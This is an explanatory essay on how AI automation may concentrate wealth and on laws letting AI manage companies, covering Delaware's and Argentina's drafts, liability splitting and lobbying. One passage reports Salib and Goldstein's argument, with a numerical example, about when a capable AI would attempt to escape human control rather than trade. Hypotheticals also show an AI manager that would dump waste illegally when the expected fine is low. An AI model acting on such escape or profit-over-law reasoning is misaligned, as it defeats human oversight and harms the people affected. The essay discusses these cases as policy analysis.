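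There is little sign yet that AI has changed how income is divided. Capital's share of net income has risen since 2000, from 17% to 22.6% by DiSalvo and York's narrowest definition, but the largest jump came in 2020 and 2021, before current AI tools existed. The top fifth of households received 52.8% of personal income in 2024 and an estimated 52.7% in 2025, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Distribution of Personal Income*.

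### Hammers and hands

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Patel, who also wrote the essay on fully automated firms, think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

In the past, capital needed labour. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer, so when the rich bought more hammers, each hammer earned less and workers became more valuable. Economists describe this with σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. In a standard model, if K is capital, L is labour and c is a constant,

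capital income / labour income = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose capital receives 40% of income and labour 60%, then capital per worker doubles. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 0.5, the ratio of capital income to labour income halves, and capital's share falls to 25%. If σ is 2, the ratio rises by about 41%, and capital's share rises to 49%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates that found capital is not a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States. This would explain why the labour share stayed fairly steady for so long while the rich kept accumulating capital.

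Full automation would remove this check, because a bakery that can buy robot bakers along with its ovens never runs short of workers. Each new oven would stay useful, and capital's share of income would rise towards 100% as owners reinvest. Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines can make a close substitute for everything people buy, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, perhaps even for high wages, but their pay would shrink towards zero as a share of total income.

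The timing is very uncertain. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Trammell and Patel cite, the median forecast for when machines could do all human work was just after 2100, with a 25% chance by 2058. The respondents hadn't seen today's models.

### Fortunes that grow at different speeds

Inequality can keep rising even after wages have gone. If one group's wealth grows two percentage points a year faster than another's, the ratio between them after t years is the starting ratio multiplied by e^(0.02t). It doubles when

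t = ln 2 / 0.02 ≈ 35 years

A family with $10 million starts out 100 times as rich as a family with $100,000. After 35 years it is 200 times as rich, and after a century about 740 times, even if both have grown richer throughout.

Ordinary differences in saving can make one family's wealth grow two percentage points a year faster than another's. If both earn a 5% return, and one reinvests 90% of it while the other reinvests half, their wealth grows by 4.5% and 2.5% a year. Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher under full automation. At a 30% return, the same two families' wealth would grow by 27% and 15% a year. With continuous compounding, the ratio between the two would then double in less than six years, compared with about 35 years at a 5% return.

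The rich can also earn higher returns. If it costs $200,000 to investigate a young company properly, an investor putting in $100 million can easily afford it, but someone with $10,000 can't. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. Trammell and Patel expect this "privatization of returns" to continue, because outsiders find it hard to judge a firm whose value lies in secret technology.

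But the rich can lose their money. Suppose a family repeatedly bets everything on ventures that are equally likely to triple its money or lose it all. Each bet has an average gain of 50%, but the chance that the family has anything left after five bets is only 1 in 32. According to Trammell and Patel, the world would eventually belong to people who save heavily and follow something close to the Kelly rule, a formula for balancing growth against the risk of ruin. AI advisers would make that rule easy to follow, so bad investments might break up fewer fortunes than they do now.

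### Getting rich without a wage

Most people who acquire capital buy it with wages. A baker who saves $5,000 a year for 40 years at a 5% return ends up with about $604,000. If nobody will pay her to bake, she has nothing to invest, so a high return doesn't help her. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

A baker with some savings would be better off but wouldn't catch up with richer people. If she has $10,000, her neighbour has $1 million, and both save and invest the same way, she will always have 1% of what he has. Today she might overtake him by earning more or founding a successful company. Trammell and Patel expect that founding a company would also stop being an option once AI does the work of entrepreneurs, since the AI's owners would then collect the rewards that now go to founders. That would leave inheritance, and an heir who squandered a fortune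 could probably never rebuild it.

Poor countries would face a similar problem. For the past 75 years they have, on average, grown faster than rich ones by importing equipment and techniques that make their workers more productive. If robots can run a factory anywhere, a large workforce no longer attracts investment. Oil or minerals might still attract it, but natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners often own them.

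The 80,000 Hours argument about power concentration adds to this, since an owner with no human workforce to persuade could also spend a growing fortune on political influence. The owner could then protect that fortune through laws as well as reinvestment.

### What economists dispute

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes the essay's claims that labour's share will go to zero and that a global, progressive tax on capital would then be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

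There are good reasons to doubt the first claim. People may want some services from other people, such as nursing, teaching or live music, even when a machine does them better. If they spent 30% of their income on such services, and all of it went to the workers, labour's share of income would stay at 30%. The top tenth would receive 66% of income instead of 78%, and workers could still save and buy shares. Trammell and Patel reply that full automation allows for some human jobs, as long as customers don't rapidly shift their spending towards human services when machine-made goods become plentiful. Nobody can yet test whether customers would do so, because most of the machine-made alternatives don't exist.

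Arithmetic also suggests that redistribution could be very effective. If labour's share is zero and the government takes 40% of all capital income and pays it out equally, the top tenth keeps 60% of its 78.3%, which is 47% of the total, and gets back a tenth of the 40%. That adds up to 51%, close to the pre-tax share the formula gives it today. The payments would also restore a way to become an owner, since the baker could save part of hers.

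After Trammell and Patel published, the economist Tom Holden pressed them to consider another option, taxing consumption. With a 25% tax on spending, $1.00 buys 80 cents' worth of goods today, and if it doubles in value before its owner spends it, it buys $1.60 worth. Waiting still doubles what the owner can buy, just as it would without the tax, so a flat consumption tax doesn't discourage saving. Trammell and Patel agree but reply that very few people could still end up with the capital and the power that comes with it. They would tax large fortunes and inheritances more heavily.

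Capital would also be harder to tax under full automation because it could move between countries faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and when one raises its taxes, he sends all new investment to the other. He would need about a decade at a 5% return to have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the other, but a year or less at a 100% return. Trammell and Patel conclude that countries would have to coordinate, though they have only a tenuous hope that this will happen.

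Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that people in these debates often leave their key assumptions unstated. Two such assumptions in this case are that property rights survive a complete change in who does the work and that AI systems keep serving their owners. A reader of the essay objected that AI systems would end up with the capital themselves, which would ruin today's rich along with everyone else.

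### New companies, old owners

Cheap AI should make it easier to start a company. Suppose a new bakery needs $200,000 for ovens and a shop, and $300,000 for a year of office salaries. If AI does the office work for $20,000, the cost of starting falls from $500,000 to $220,000, and more people can afford to try. Open-weight models help because newcomers can run them without a leading AI company's permission, and because they limit what those companies can charge.

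But the existing chain saves on its office too. Ovens and premises now make up 91% of the newcomer's costs, up from 40%. As AI does more of the work, a new company depends more on money and less on the talent and effort that a founder without money could offer.

Easy entry also keeps profits down. Suppose AI cuts the cost of making a loaf from $3.20 to $2.40. A chain without rivals could keep charging $4.00 and double its profit per loaf to $1.60. If anyone can open a bakery with the same AI, the price might fall to $2.60, and customers would get most of the benefit. The newsletter business that Claude Fable 5.2 designed for Mollick has the same weakness, since anyone with a subscription could ask for a similar one. Easy entry might therefore help customers more than it helps founders who hope to get rich, as long as customers still have an income.

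Competition would probably do less to spread capital income. The Treasury divides this income into a normal return on investment and a "supernormal" part above it, which can come from market power or luck. The top tenth receives 82.1% of the supernormal part and 75.0% of the normal part. If competition eliminated all supernormal profits in an economy without wages, and nothing else changed, the top tenth's share of all income would fall from 78% to 75%.

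Large firms are ahead in adopting AI, and recent data on small businesses' income are also discouraging for newcomers. Equitable Growth's *U.S. income data for 2024* reports that private business income in the pandemic era rose by 2.7% a year for the top tenth of households. For the smaller businesses of the "upper 40 percent", it shrank by 3.8 points a year. That divergence began before AI agents could do much, so AI didn't cause it. These figures also measure concentration only indirectly, because a household's business income can rise without its company taking customers from anyone.

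Very small firms run mainly by AI, such as Andon Market, have yet to show that they can challenge large ones. A few successes could quickly change that, because others could copy the method at little cost.

Anthropic is a better example of a newcomer that succeeded. Its founders left OpenAI to start it, and about five years later it made the largest public share offering ever (ABC News, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). But established companies own a good part of it. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies together bought $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering. Competing with the companies that make the best AI is also very expensive, even though AI may make it cheap to start a newsletter. Anthropic has committed roughly $900 billion,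 nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

The offering also partly eases the worry that the returns from AI will stay private. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* that ordinary Americans could soon own Anthropic shares through index funds and retirement plans. But they missed the growth of its first five years, and people without savings don't benefit.

Earlier technologies often ruined leading companies. A Kodak engineer built the first digital camera in 1975, and Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Inventors don't always collect the profits either. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth from railways went to people who bought and sold the goods they carried, and a smaller part to the railways' owners and engineers.

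A company's failure doesn't necessarily displace its shareholders, however. An investor who owned shares in both Kodak and the makers of digital cameras would have lost on one and gained on the others. Index funds make this protection cheap. Industrialisation did displace the landed aristocracy, because their wealth was in land when factories became the better investment. Today's rich could be displaced in the same way if the most valuable assets of an automated economy were things they don't own and can't easily buy. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic suggest they are trying to avoid this.

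### Control without wealth

Wealth and control roughly go together in a company with one vote per share. Dual-class shares can separate them, because some shares carry more votes than others. If a bakery's founder keeps 10% of the shares, and hers carry ten votes each while the rest carry one, she has 100 votes for every 90 that everyone else has, and wins every ordinary ballot.

Dual-class shares are becoming common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Large investors have opposed these structures for years but keep buying the shares. Since 1980, technology companies that went public with dual-class shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points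 over their first three years. This may simply be because the most promising companies are the ones that can insist on dual-class shares.

Anthropic's filing of October 2026 takes the separation further, with five classes.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders, including the founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all of them |
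| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| E | Employees | No meaningful claim | Only on certain protections |

Shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote, so the founders can choose them even if every public shareholder objects. Issuing more ordinary shares doesn't dilute the founders' 50.1% of the vote (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg reports that they could give away 98% and still keep their voting power. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the founder share, its votes generally follow those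 of the Class A shareholders.

The founders' control ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their company for 90 days, but the trust's share has no expiry date. Its trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and Zinner reports that the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree, but that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

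Redistributing wealth would do little to redistribute this kind of control. If the founders gave their ordinary shares to a million poor families, those families would receive any dividends but still couldn't win a vote. Amazon owns more than a seventh of Anthropic's stock but has no general vote. Even a tax on capital that spread ownership widely could leave the same few people choosing the board.

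Entrenched control can also make a company focus less on profit. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' interests against the company's public purpose and the people its actions affect, and shareholders who want faster returns can't replace them. Whether this protects anyone depends on the judgement of the founders and trustees.

The trustees' choices matter outside Anthropic because they pick the board that oversees the people who train Claude. They don't approve individual refusals or set strategy. But if thousands of companies used Claude as their manager, those companies' shareholders would have no vote on what it would refuse to do, and could only switch to another developer's model. Competition for customers would limit the founders' power more than any shareholder vote could.

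## Can the law shield a company that no human runs?

The law already lets human owners leave almost every decision to AI and keep their limited liability. Lawyers disagree about whether a company could keep operating after losing its last owner. In 2026 Delaware and Argentina drew up plans to let AI manage companies openly. Both plans attach a person or organisation to each company, but having someone to sue doesn't guarantee that victims will recover their losses. A company with $100,000 can do $10 million of damage, and AI makes it cheap to divide one business into many companies that each hold little money.

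### A company whose last member leaves

A Delaware corporation needs human directors, but a limited liability company, or LLC, doesn't. An LLC is a more flexible kind of American company, owned by its "members" and run largely according to a contract called the operating agreement. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern pointed out that this contract could put a computer program in charge.

In Bayern's route, someone forms an LLC and becomes its only member. She writes an operating agreement that commits the company to carry out a program's decisions, and she gives the company some money. Then she withdraws, leaving the company with no members. It still owns the money, and the agreement still binds it to follow the program. The program can in effect own property and make contracts, although no legislature has made it a legal person.

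The human's withdrawal is the doubtful step, because under a model act that many American states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule, since it isn't on the act's list of rules that an agreement may not change. In a variant, two LLCs become each other's only member before the human leaves both, so neither is ever without a member.

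The lawyer Matthew Scherer argued in 2018 that courts should reject Bayern's reading. A judge could reason that an operating agreement is a contract for members, and that legislators never meant it to outlive all of them. It is also unclear who would sue to enforce it. No court seems to have ruled on the question, perhaps because few owners would want to withdraw and give up both the profits and the power to stop the program.

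The law professor Lynn LoPucki called such companies "algorithmic entities" in a 2018 article, and a December 2026 paper by Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre calls them "machine corporations". LoPucki thought the law allowed them well beyond Bayern's LLC. According to *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025), his analysis of several jurisdictions found them possible without any change to company law. A 2023 article in *Science*, co-written by the entrepreneur John Nay, was more cautious. As Stan summarises it in *Delaware AIC* (2026), nothing in several states' law clearly stops an AI from running a company.

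The dispute about the last member may matter less than it seems, because a company is just as free of human judgement if its owner remains a member and collects the dividends but never looks at what it does.

### Why one state's ban might not be enough

LoPucki doubted that any government could enforce a ban on algorithmic entities, because states and countries compete to attract company registrations by offering permissive rules, a practice called charter competition. An American company can register in a state where it does no business, and other states generally accept that state's law on the company's internal affairs, including who may manage it.

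The state that registers a company collects the fees, while any harm may happen elsewhere. Delaware's plan includes an annual tax of $1,000 on each AI-managed company, so 100,000 of them would bring in $100 million a year. A state that banned these companies would lose the fees, and those registered elsewhere might still do business with its residents.

LoPucki also pointed out that companies can move their registration easily and that governments often don't know who controls them. In March 2025 the U.S. Treasury gave up one chance to find out when it exempted domestic companies from a new duty to report their real owners. LoPucki expected algorithmic entities to do best at first in crime, where having no human controller helps most.

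Other company lawyers think charter competition is weaker than this. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued in 2002 that states other than Delaware make little effort to attract companies. Some also argue that competition improves the law, because investors pay less for shares in a company whose managers can cheat them. This pressure may protect shareholders, but not a factory's neighbours. They have no say in where the company registers, so a state loses no registrations by neglecting them.

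There are signs that states are competing over AI. Delaware News, the state's press service, quoted Senator Stephanie Hansen as saying that testing AI in corporate governance would put Delaware "ahead of other states". *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that several states already recognise businesses governed by blockchain software (a blockchain is a digital ledger shared by many computers). Delaware has the most to protect, with nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500.

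Even so, a state can regulate what companies do within its borders. California could require insurance from every firm whose vans use its roads, wherever the firm is registered. LoPucki's argument is therefore stronger for a business that exists only online than for one with premises the state can close, such as a bakery.

### What Delaware would allow

The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill of 2 June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, which an AI agent manages without routine human supervision. During the trial, AICs could exist only in a "regulatory sandbox", where the state supervises tests and can waive some of its rules. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the law would expire 36 months after enactment.

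An AIC has exactly one member, which in the trial must be a Delaware organisation with a named person as its contact. An AIC may deal only with other organisations, so it could supply bread to a supermarket chain but couldn't sell a loaf to a passer-by. It must tell its trading partners that the test is temporary and that its owner has liability protection, but nobody has to warn passers-by, who could still get hurt.

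The draft prevents the use of Bayern's method for AICs. An AIC dissolves when it has no member, and its operating agreement can't change that. One AIC also can't be a member of another, which rules out the two-company version of the method. But the draft doesn't change ordinary LLC law, so someone could still try to use Bayern's method to create an LLC without members.

Outsiders would learn little about the trial while it lasted. The records companies submit to the regulators would not be public, although the regulators could share them with other agencies or a grand jury. The regulators' committee may publish interim results and must publish a final report within six months of the last test. This confidentiality protects trade secrets, but a neighbour might not hear about a near miss until after an accident. Nobody could appeal to a court against the committee's decision to admit, reject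 or expel a company.

The plan's main public advocates also have an interest in it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) presented it in July in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Nay is chief executive of the AI company Norm Ai. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, who would chair the committee and set the minimum capital for each AIC. The committee would have ten voting members, including the Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice, so she could not decide alone.

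Delaware had not introduced the bill in its legislature by 19 November 2026, when Quinn described it as still a draft. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October asking for documents.

### Argentina's "non-human corporation"

Argentina's government sent Congress its own bill on 29 May 2026, as part of a new general law on companies. The bill has no trial stage. The preliminary draft, *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), would let any type of company declare itself automated if it operated through AI and needed no staff for its ordinary business. The company would have to put "Automatizada" in its name and be liable with its own assets for any harm its AI caused.

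Argentina's government promised more autonomy in its publicity than the draft law gives. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reports that human shareholders would be optional. The draft still defines a company as one or more persons who contribute to a business, so an automated company would need a member, but that member could be another company.

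The bill includes a separate form modelled on the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, whose members govern it through programs on a blockchain. Even this form needs a human representative to sign for it and a human promoter, who has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. The promoter's liability to outsiders ends once the company is properly registered, before it has had much chance to do harm.

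The government made concessions after the bill met criticism. Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, reports that the governing bloc revived the committee debate on 11 August. By 20 August, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), the bloc's Senate leader, Patricia Bullrich, had promised to rule out companies with no human involvement by making a responsible person compulsory. However, the responsible person could be a legal person, meaning another company. Unless the final text also requires a human behind that company, a second automated company could answer for the first.

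At that point the bill was still in the Senate's General Legislation Committee, which was hearing experts. A rival bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, also covers automated companies. Its title, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, refers to human responsibility.

| | Delaware's draft | Argentina's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Supervised tests of up to 24 months | General law with no trial |
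| Owner | One member, which must be an organisation during the trial | At least one member, which can be another company |
| Required human | A contact person for the member | A representative and a promoter for the DAO form; a responsible person or company for automated companies if the August change passes |
| Business | Only what its stated purpose covers, and no banking | Any lawful activity if it states no purpose |
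| Who pays for harm | The company, whose member must keep it "adequately capitalized" | The company |
| When owners may have to pay | Fraud, wilful lawbreaking or business outside the stated purpose | When a court finds that someone used the company to break the law or defeat other people's rights |
| Public records | Company filings, but not what the trial's regulators collect | A free public file without accounts |
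| Latest status | Not introduced by 19 November 2026 | In Senate committee on 20 August 2026 |

### A $10 million harm

Suppose an AI-managed company bakes bread for supermarkets. The AI postpones an oven repair, and a gas explosion does $10 million of damage to 100 neighbouring homes. The company has $100,000, no insurance and no other debts.

Under ordinary limited liability, the neighbours share the $100,000. Each receives $1,000 against an average loss of $100,000. The owner loses the company but keeps any dividends she took out lawfully in earlier years. If the law had required $2 million of insurance, each neighbour would receive $21,000, which still leaves them with most of the loss.

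In Argentina, the neighbours could ask a court to hold the company's owners liable. They wouldn't have to prove intent to defraud, but under the draft, judges are to use this power sparingly, and a postponed repair probably wouldn't justify it.

Delaware's draft is harder to apply. It protects the owner against claims that the AIC was merely her instrument or agent, but only if the company was "adequately capitalized" at the time. Among other things, this means having enough capital for its type of business. The neighbours could argue that $100,000 was never enough for a company with gas ovens.

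The neighbours might recover more under another clause, which requires the owner to add money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised and lets creditors enforce that duty. Debts count in the calculation, so after the explosion she would have to add at least $9.9 million. Taken literally, this would almost abolish limited liability. But the draft also protects her from liability for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". The neighbours might recover everything or $1,000 each, depending on which clause a judge preferred. The legislature could resolve the conflict with one sentence.

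The draft does make fault easier to prove. It presumes that an AI agent knows whatever it can derive from its data and training, and intends the consequences that a prudent person would foresee. So the company couldn't easily defend itself by claiming that nobody there had known about the oven.

### One business, a hundred companies

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that owners of AI companies could easily get around the obvious remedy, a rule making every company hold more capital (Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). Creating another AI company costs almost nothing, so they can split a business into many companies with little money in each.

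Suppose the baking industry has 100 bakeries with $10 million between them. The law requires each company to hold at least $100,000. One bakery then explodes and does $10 million of damage.

| How the owner divides the business | Assets in each company | Victims receive | Victims lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | $10 million | $10 million | Nothing |
| 10 companies with 10 bakeries each | $1 million | $1 million | $9 million |
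| 20 companies with 5 bakeries each | $500,000 | $500,000 | $9.5 million |
| 100 companies with 1 bakery each | $100,000 | $100,000 | $9.9 million |

Every version is legal, and the business has the same money and ovens in each. A ban on very small companies wouldn't help much. Zucca notes that companies with only a few units each keep most of the protection, and here victims bear 95% of the loss with groups of five.

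Human owners have long split businesses into many companies to limit their liability. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a New York taxi sued a man who allegedly owned ten companies with two cabs each. Each cab carried only the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that splitting the fleet was not, by itself, enough to make the owner pay. Paperwork used to partly limit the practice, since each company needs its own accounts, contracts and tax returns. If AI can do that work reliably, splitting a business into a hundred companies will cost little more than the registration fees. Delaware's $1,000 annual tax and its approval process would slow this down during the trial period.

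Zucca next considers companies that all run on the same model. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a $1 million accident each year. If the accidents are independent, an insurer can expect about ten a year, and very rarely more than twenty. It could charge each company a little over $10,000 and almost always have enough to pay. But if the accidents all come from one flaw in the shared model, there might be none for decades and then 1,000 in the same year. The average cost would still be $10 million a year, but the insurer would need $1 billion at once.

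The developer is in the best position to prevent a flaw like that. Zucca argues that developers now bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause. He compares this to a securitisation, in which a bank bundles loans and sells them to investors. Banks often have to keep 5% of the risk so that they have a reason to lend carefully. In the bakery example, 5% of the unpaid $9.9 million is $495,000. Zucca concludes that the developer would have to bear nearly all of the $9.9 million to have the right incentive, or the full $10 million if nobody could observe how careful the developer had been.

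Ordinary solvency rules might not account for a rare shared failure at all. Insurance regulation often requires enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If a shared failure happens once in 300 years, it falls outside that requirement, so the required capital stays the same even if the developer makes the failure ten times rarer.

Zucca would combine the liabilities of all companies under common control, which in the bakery example would make the full $10 million available again. He would also make developers liable for defects and require them to hold capital to cover that liability. Combining liabilities would be difficult because, as LoPucki observes, governments often don't know who controls a company. Developers are easier to find, because only a few companies make the leading models. But strict liability might lead them to refuse risky customers or charge them more, and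 the developer of an open-weight model may not know who is using it.

### Why punishment may deter less

The neighbours want compensation, but the law also tries to deter companies from causing harm. Suppose a company can save $1 million by dumping waste illegally, with a 10% chance of being caught and fined $5 million. The expected fine is $500,000, so an AI that counts only money would dump the waste. A human manager who faced a 10% chance of prison might refuse, even if the company would profit.

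A fine of more than $10 million would make the dumping unprofitable, but not for a company with only $100,000 to lose. Prison threatens a manager just as much when the company is poor, so it is most useful against companies with few assets, which the owners of an AI business could easily create. But the threat of prison is far from a perfect deterrent even with human managers, as Volkswagen's engineers showed.

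A company that no human runs might still have human officers on paper. *Machine organizations* points out that jailing an officer who doesn't do the job leaves the organisation working as before. It also says American law is unclear on whether a machine can commit a crime.

American food law can hold executives criminally responsible for violations they didn't personally commit. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in one of its warehouses, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem. He was fined $250. The court also allowed executives to argue that they had been powerless to prevent a violation, which might be true of a figurehead in an AI-managed company.

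AI could also make some punishments more effective. A well-designed fine would deter an AI manager that always compares the expected fine with the expected gain more consistently than it would deter a person who assumes he won't get caught. A court could also order a company to replace its AI, and if thousands of companies used the same model, one conviction might lead the developer to correct it for all of them. But fines would work only if the company had enough money to pay them, and somebody would have to discover the offence.

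### Making one human answerable

The simplest response is to require every automated company to name a human who is accountable for it. Victims would then at least know whom to contact. Argentina's Senate is moving towards a version of this rule.

Unlimited liability wouldn't necessarily get the bakery's neighbours much money. If the liable person has $50,000 in savings, the neighbours could collect $150,000 instead of $100,000, or 1.5% of their losses. Someone with few assets might also take the job for a low salary. A 1% chance per year of losing $50,000 costs her $500 a year on average, so the company might be able to get around the rule by paying her a few thousand dollars a year.

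The prospect of prison would make her charge more to take the post, but it would be unfair to punish her for decisions she couldn't influence. If the law held her responsible only for what she could have prevented, the company could protect her by giving her no power. The post would therefore have to come with the right to see the company's records and stop its AI. She would also need enough time to use that right, and the shortage of human time is what makes it expensive to review each decision.

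Delaware's draft has parts of such a rule. The organisation that owns an AIC must swear that it can shut down the agent, and it may inspect any record the AIC keeps. If the AIC loses its AI manager, the owner must appoint another within 30 days and run the business until then. But these duties fall on an organisation, whose own managers could be several steps away from the bakery. The draft doesn't require any of them to look at the AI's decisions while things seem to be going well.

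### The case for giving these companies legal status

A company's registration also gives the state some power over it. Delaware's draft would let the Secretary of State suspend a test and order the AIC dissolved on reasonable suspicion that the AIC was breaking the law or harming residents. Creditors could ask a court to dissolve an AIC that was short of capital. An AI agent that operates without a company has no registration to cancel and may have no known address.

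Dissolution ends the company, but the owner could run the same software in a new one, possibly in another state. Delaware could refuse to admit the owner to the trial again, but the owner could still form an ordinary LLC without the regulators' approval.

*How to Count AIs* proposes the "A-corp" to address a more basic difficulty, which is that victims have to know who harmed them before they can sue. Suppose a gas explosion harms the neighbours after one copy of a model ordered the wrong valve, another cancelled the inspection, and a helper program that no longer exists approved both decisions. It is hard to say which of these is "the AI" that caused the explosion, or whose AI it was. With an A-corp, all of them would act for one registered company with identifiable human owners, so the neighbours could sue the company without first deciding what counts as a single AI.

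*How to Count AIs* relies on incentives and selection to keep the agents inside an A-corp in order. A company that lets careless agents spend its money will lose it, so the company has a reason to control who can act in its name. This reasoning is convincing for mistakes that cost the company money but weaker for harm to outsiders when the company can't pay, so A-corps would still need capital rules or insurance.

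The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), arguing that giving some AI systems their own rights to own property, make contracts and sue would make people safer. They are concerned about capable AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. If people can switch such a system off or take whatever it produces, it gains little from cooperating. People know this, so they have reason to strike first.

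Suppose an AI values escaping human control at 100 and thinks an attempt has a 20% chance of success, so the attempt is worth 20 to it. If it gains nothing by cooperating, it should try to escape. If it could gain 30 through lawful trade, and would lose that by trying to escape, it does better to cooperate. People benefit too, because they get what it sells. But a more capable successor with a 50% chance of escape would value the attempt at 50, so trade worth 30 would no longer deter it.

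Neither an AIC nor an A-corp would create this incentive, because the profits belong to the human or corporate owner. The AI would have to own something itself. That might reduce the danger of a sudden attack but increase the danger of gradual disempowerment, since AI systems that could keep their earnings might eventually hold much of the economy's wealth. Salib and Goldstein's case is therefore strongest if violent conflict is the greater risk.

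### Bans on AI personhood

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 moved in the opposite direction by passing laws against treating AI as a legal person. These laws would block Salib and Goldstein's proposal in those states. They affect automated companies much less, because a company is a legal person whether or not it uses AI. An Idaho LLC that follows a program's advice on every decision doesn't need the program to be a legal person.

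Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar AI from owning property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. An Ohio company therefore couldn't name an AI as its manager, as an AIC does, but it could still comply by having a human manager approve everything an AI proposed. If both this bill and Delaware's passed, Ohio would have to decide how to treat a Delaware AIC that wanted to do business in Ohio.

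Under California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, including that their conduct didn't cause the damage or that nobody could have foreseen it.

If the bakery had exploded in California, AB 316 would have barred both the company and the developer from using the AI's independence as a defence. But the law doesn't make the company's owners pay its debts, so the neighbours would still collect only $100,000 from the company. They would have a better chance of full compensation if they sued the developer. The developer could reply that it had never seen the oven, and the neighbours would have to show that its model was defective or that it had been careless.

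## How could money, dependence and force protect automated companies?

Lawmakers who give automated companies limited liability can also take it away. A company would be safer if it could influence those lawmakers, or if closing it would hurt the public more than leaving it open. AI companies and their investors spent heavily on American politics in 2026 but had little success in elections. Dependence and secrecy already protect some companies, though people still run all of them. Automated force is the most speculative protection, and it would probably matter more if a government controlled it than if a company did.

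### How profits could buy better rules

Kulveit and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a profitable company spends on lobbying, campaigns and advertising, and lawmakers respond with friendlier rules. Those rules raise the company's profit, which pays for more influence. Human-run tobacco companies did this for decades. Nobody has to plan the loop, because a company that lobbies against a costly rule is only protecting next year's profit.

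Governments and public opinion might keep companies in check, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that a company can use the same connections to weaken its overseers. A remedy can also create a new dependence. If the state taxes automated companies and supports everyone who has lost a wage, households depend less on the companies but more on a state that no longer needs household taxes. Some oil-rich states are already in a similar position because they live mainly on oil revenue, which they can use to buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

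The loop doesn't have to run out of control. Suppose an automated bakery chain spends $1 million on influence and wins a change in the rules that earns it $5 million before lawmakers reverse it. If the chain spends a tenth of that on more influence, with the same success, the second round costs $500,000 and the third $250,000, and the total approaches $2 million. In general, each round is larger than the last only if

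s × R > 1

where s is the share of the gain that the company spends on influence and R is its gain per dollar spent. The chain spends a tenth of its gains, so R would have to be more than 10.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI might find new ways to turn economic power into political power, which would raise R. Opponents can lower R by spending their own money, and it should also fall over time if companies ask for the easiest favours first. Nobody has measured R for AI companies, but the 2026 midterm elections gave some idea of what their money could buy.

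### Election money

American companies can't give money directly to candidates for Congress, but since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, they can spend as much as they like on elections independently. Most companies that do so use super PACs, committees that can raise unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The decision doesn't depend on how many people a company employs.

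Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that don't name their donors. The money went to two opposing camps. Leading the Future, whose main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a national law overriding state AI laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

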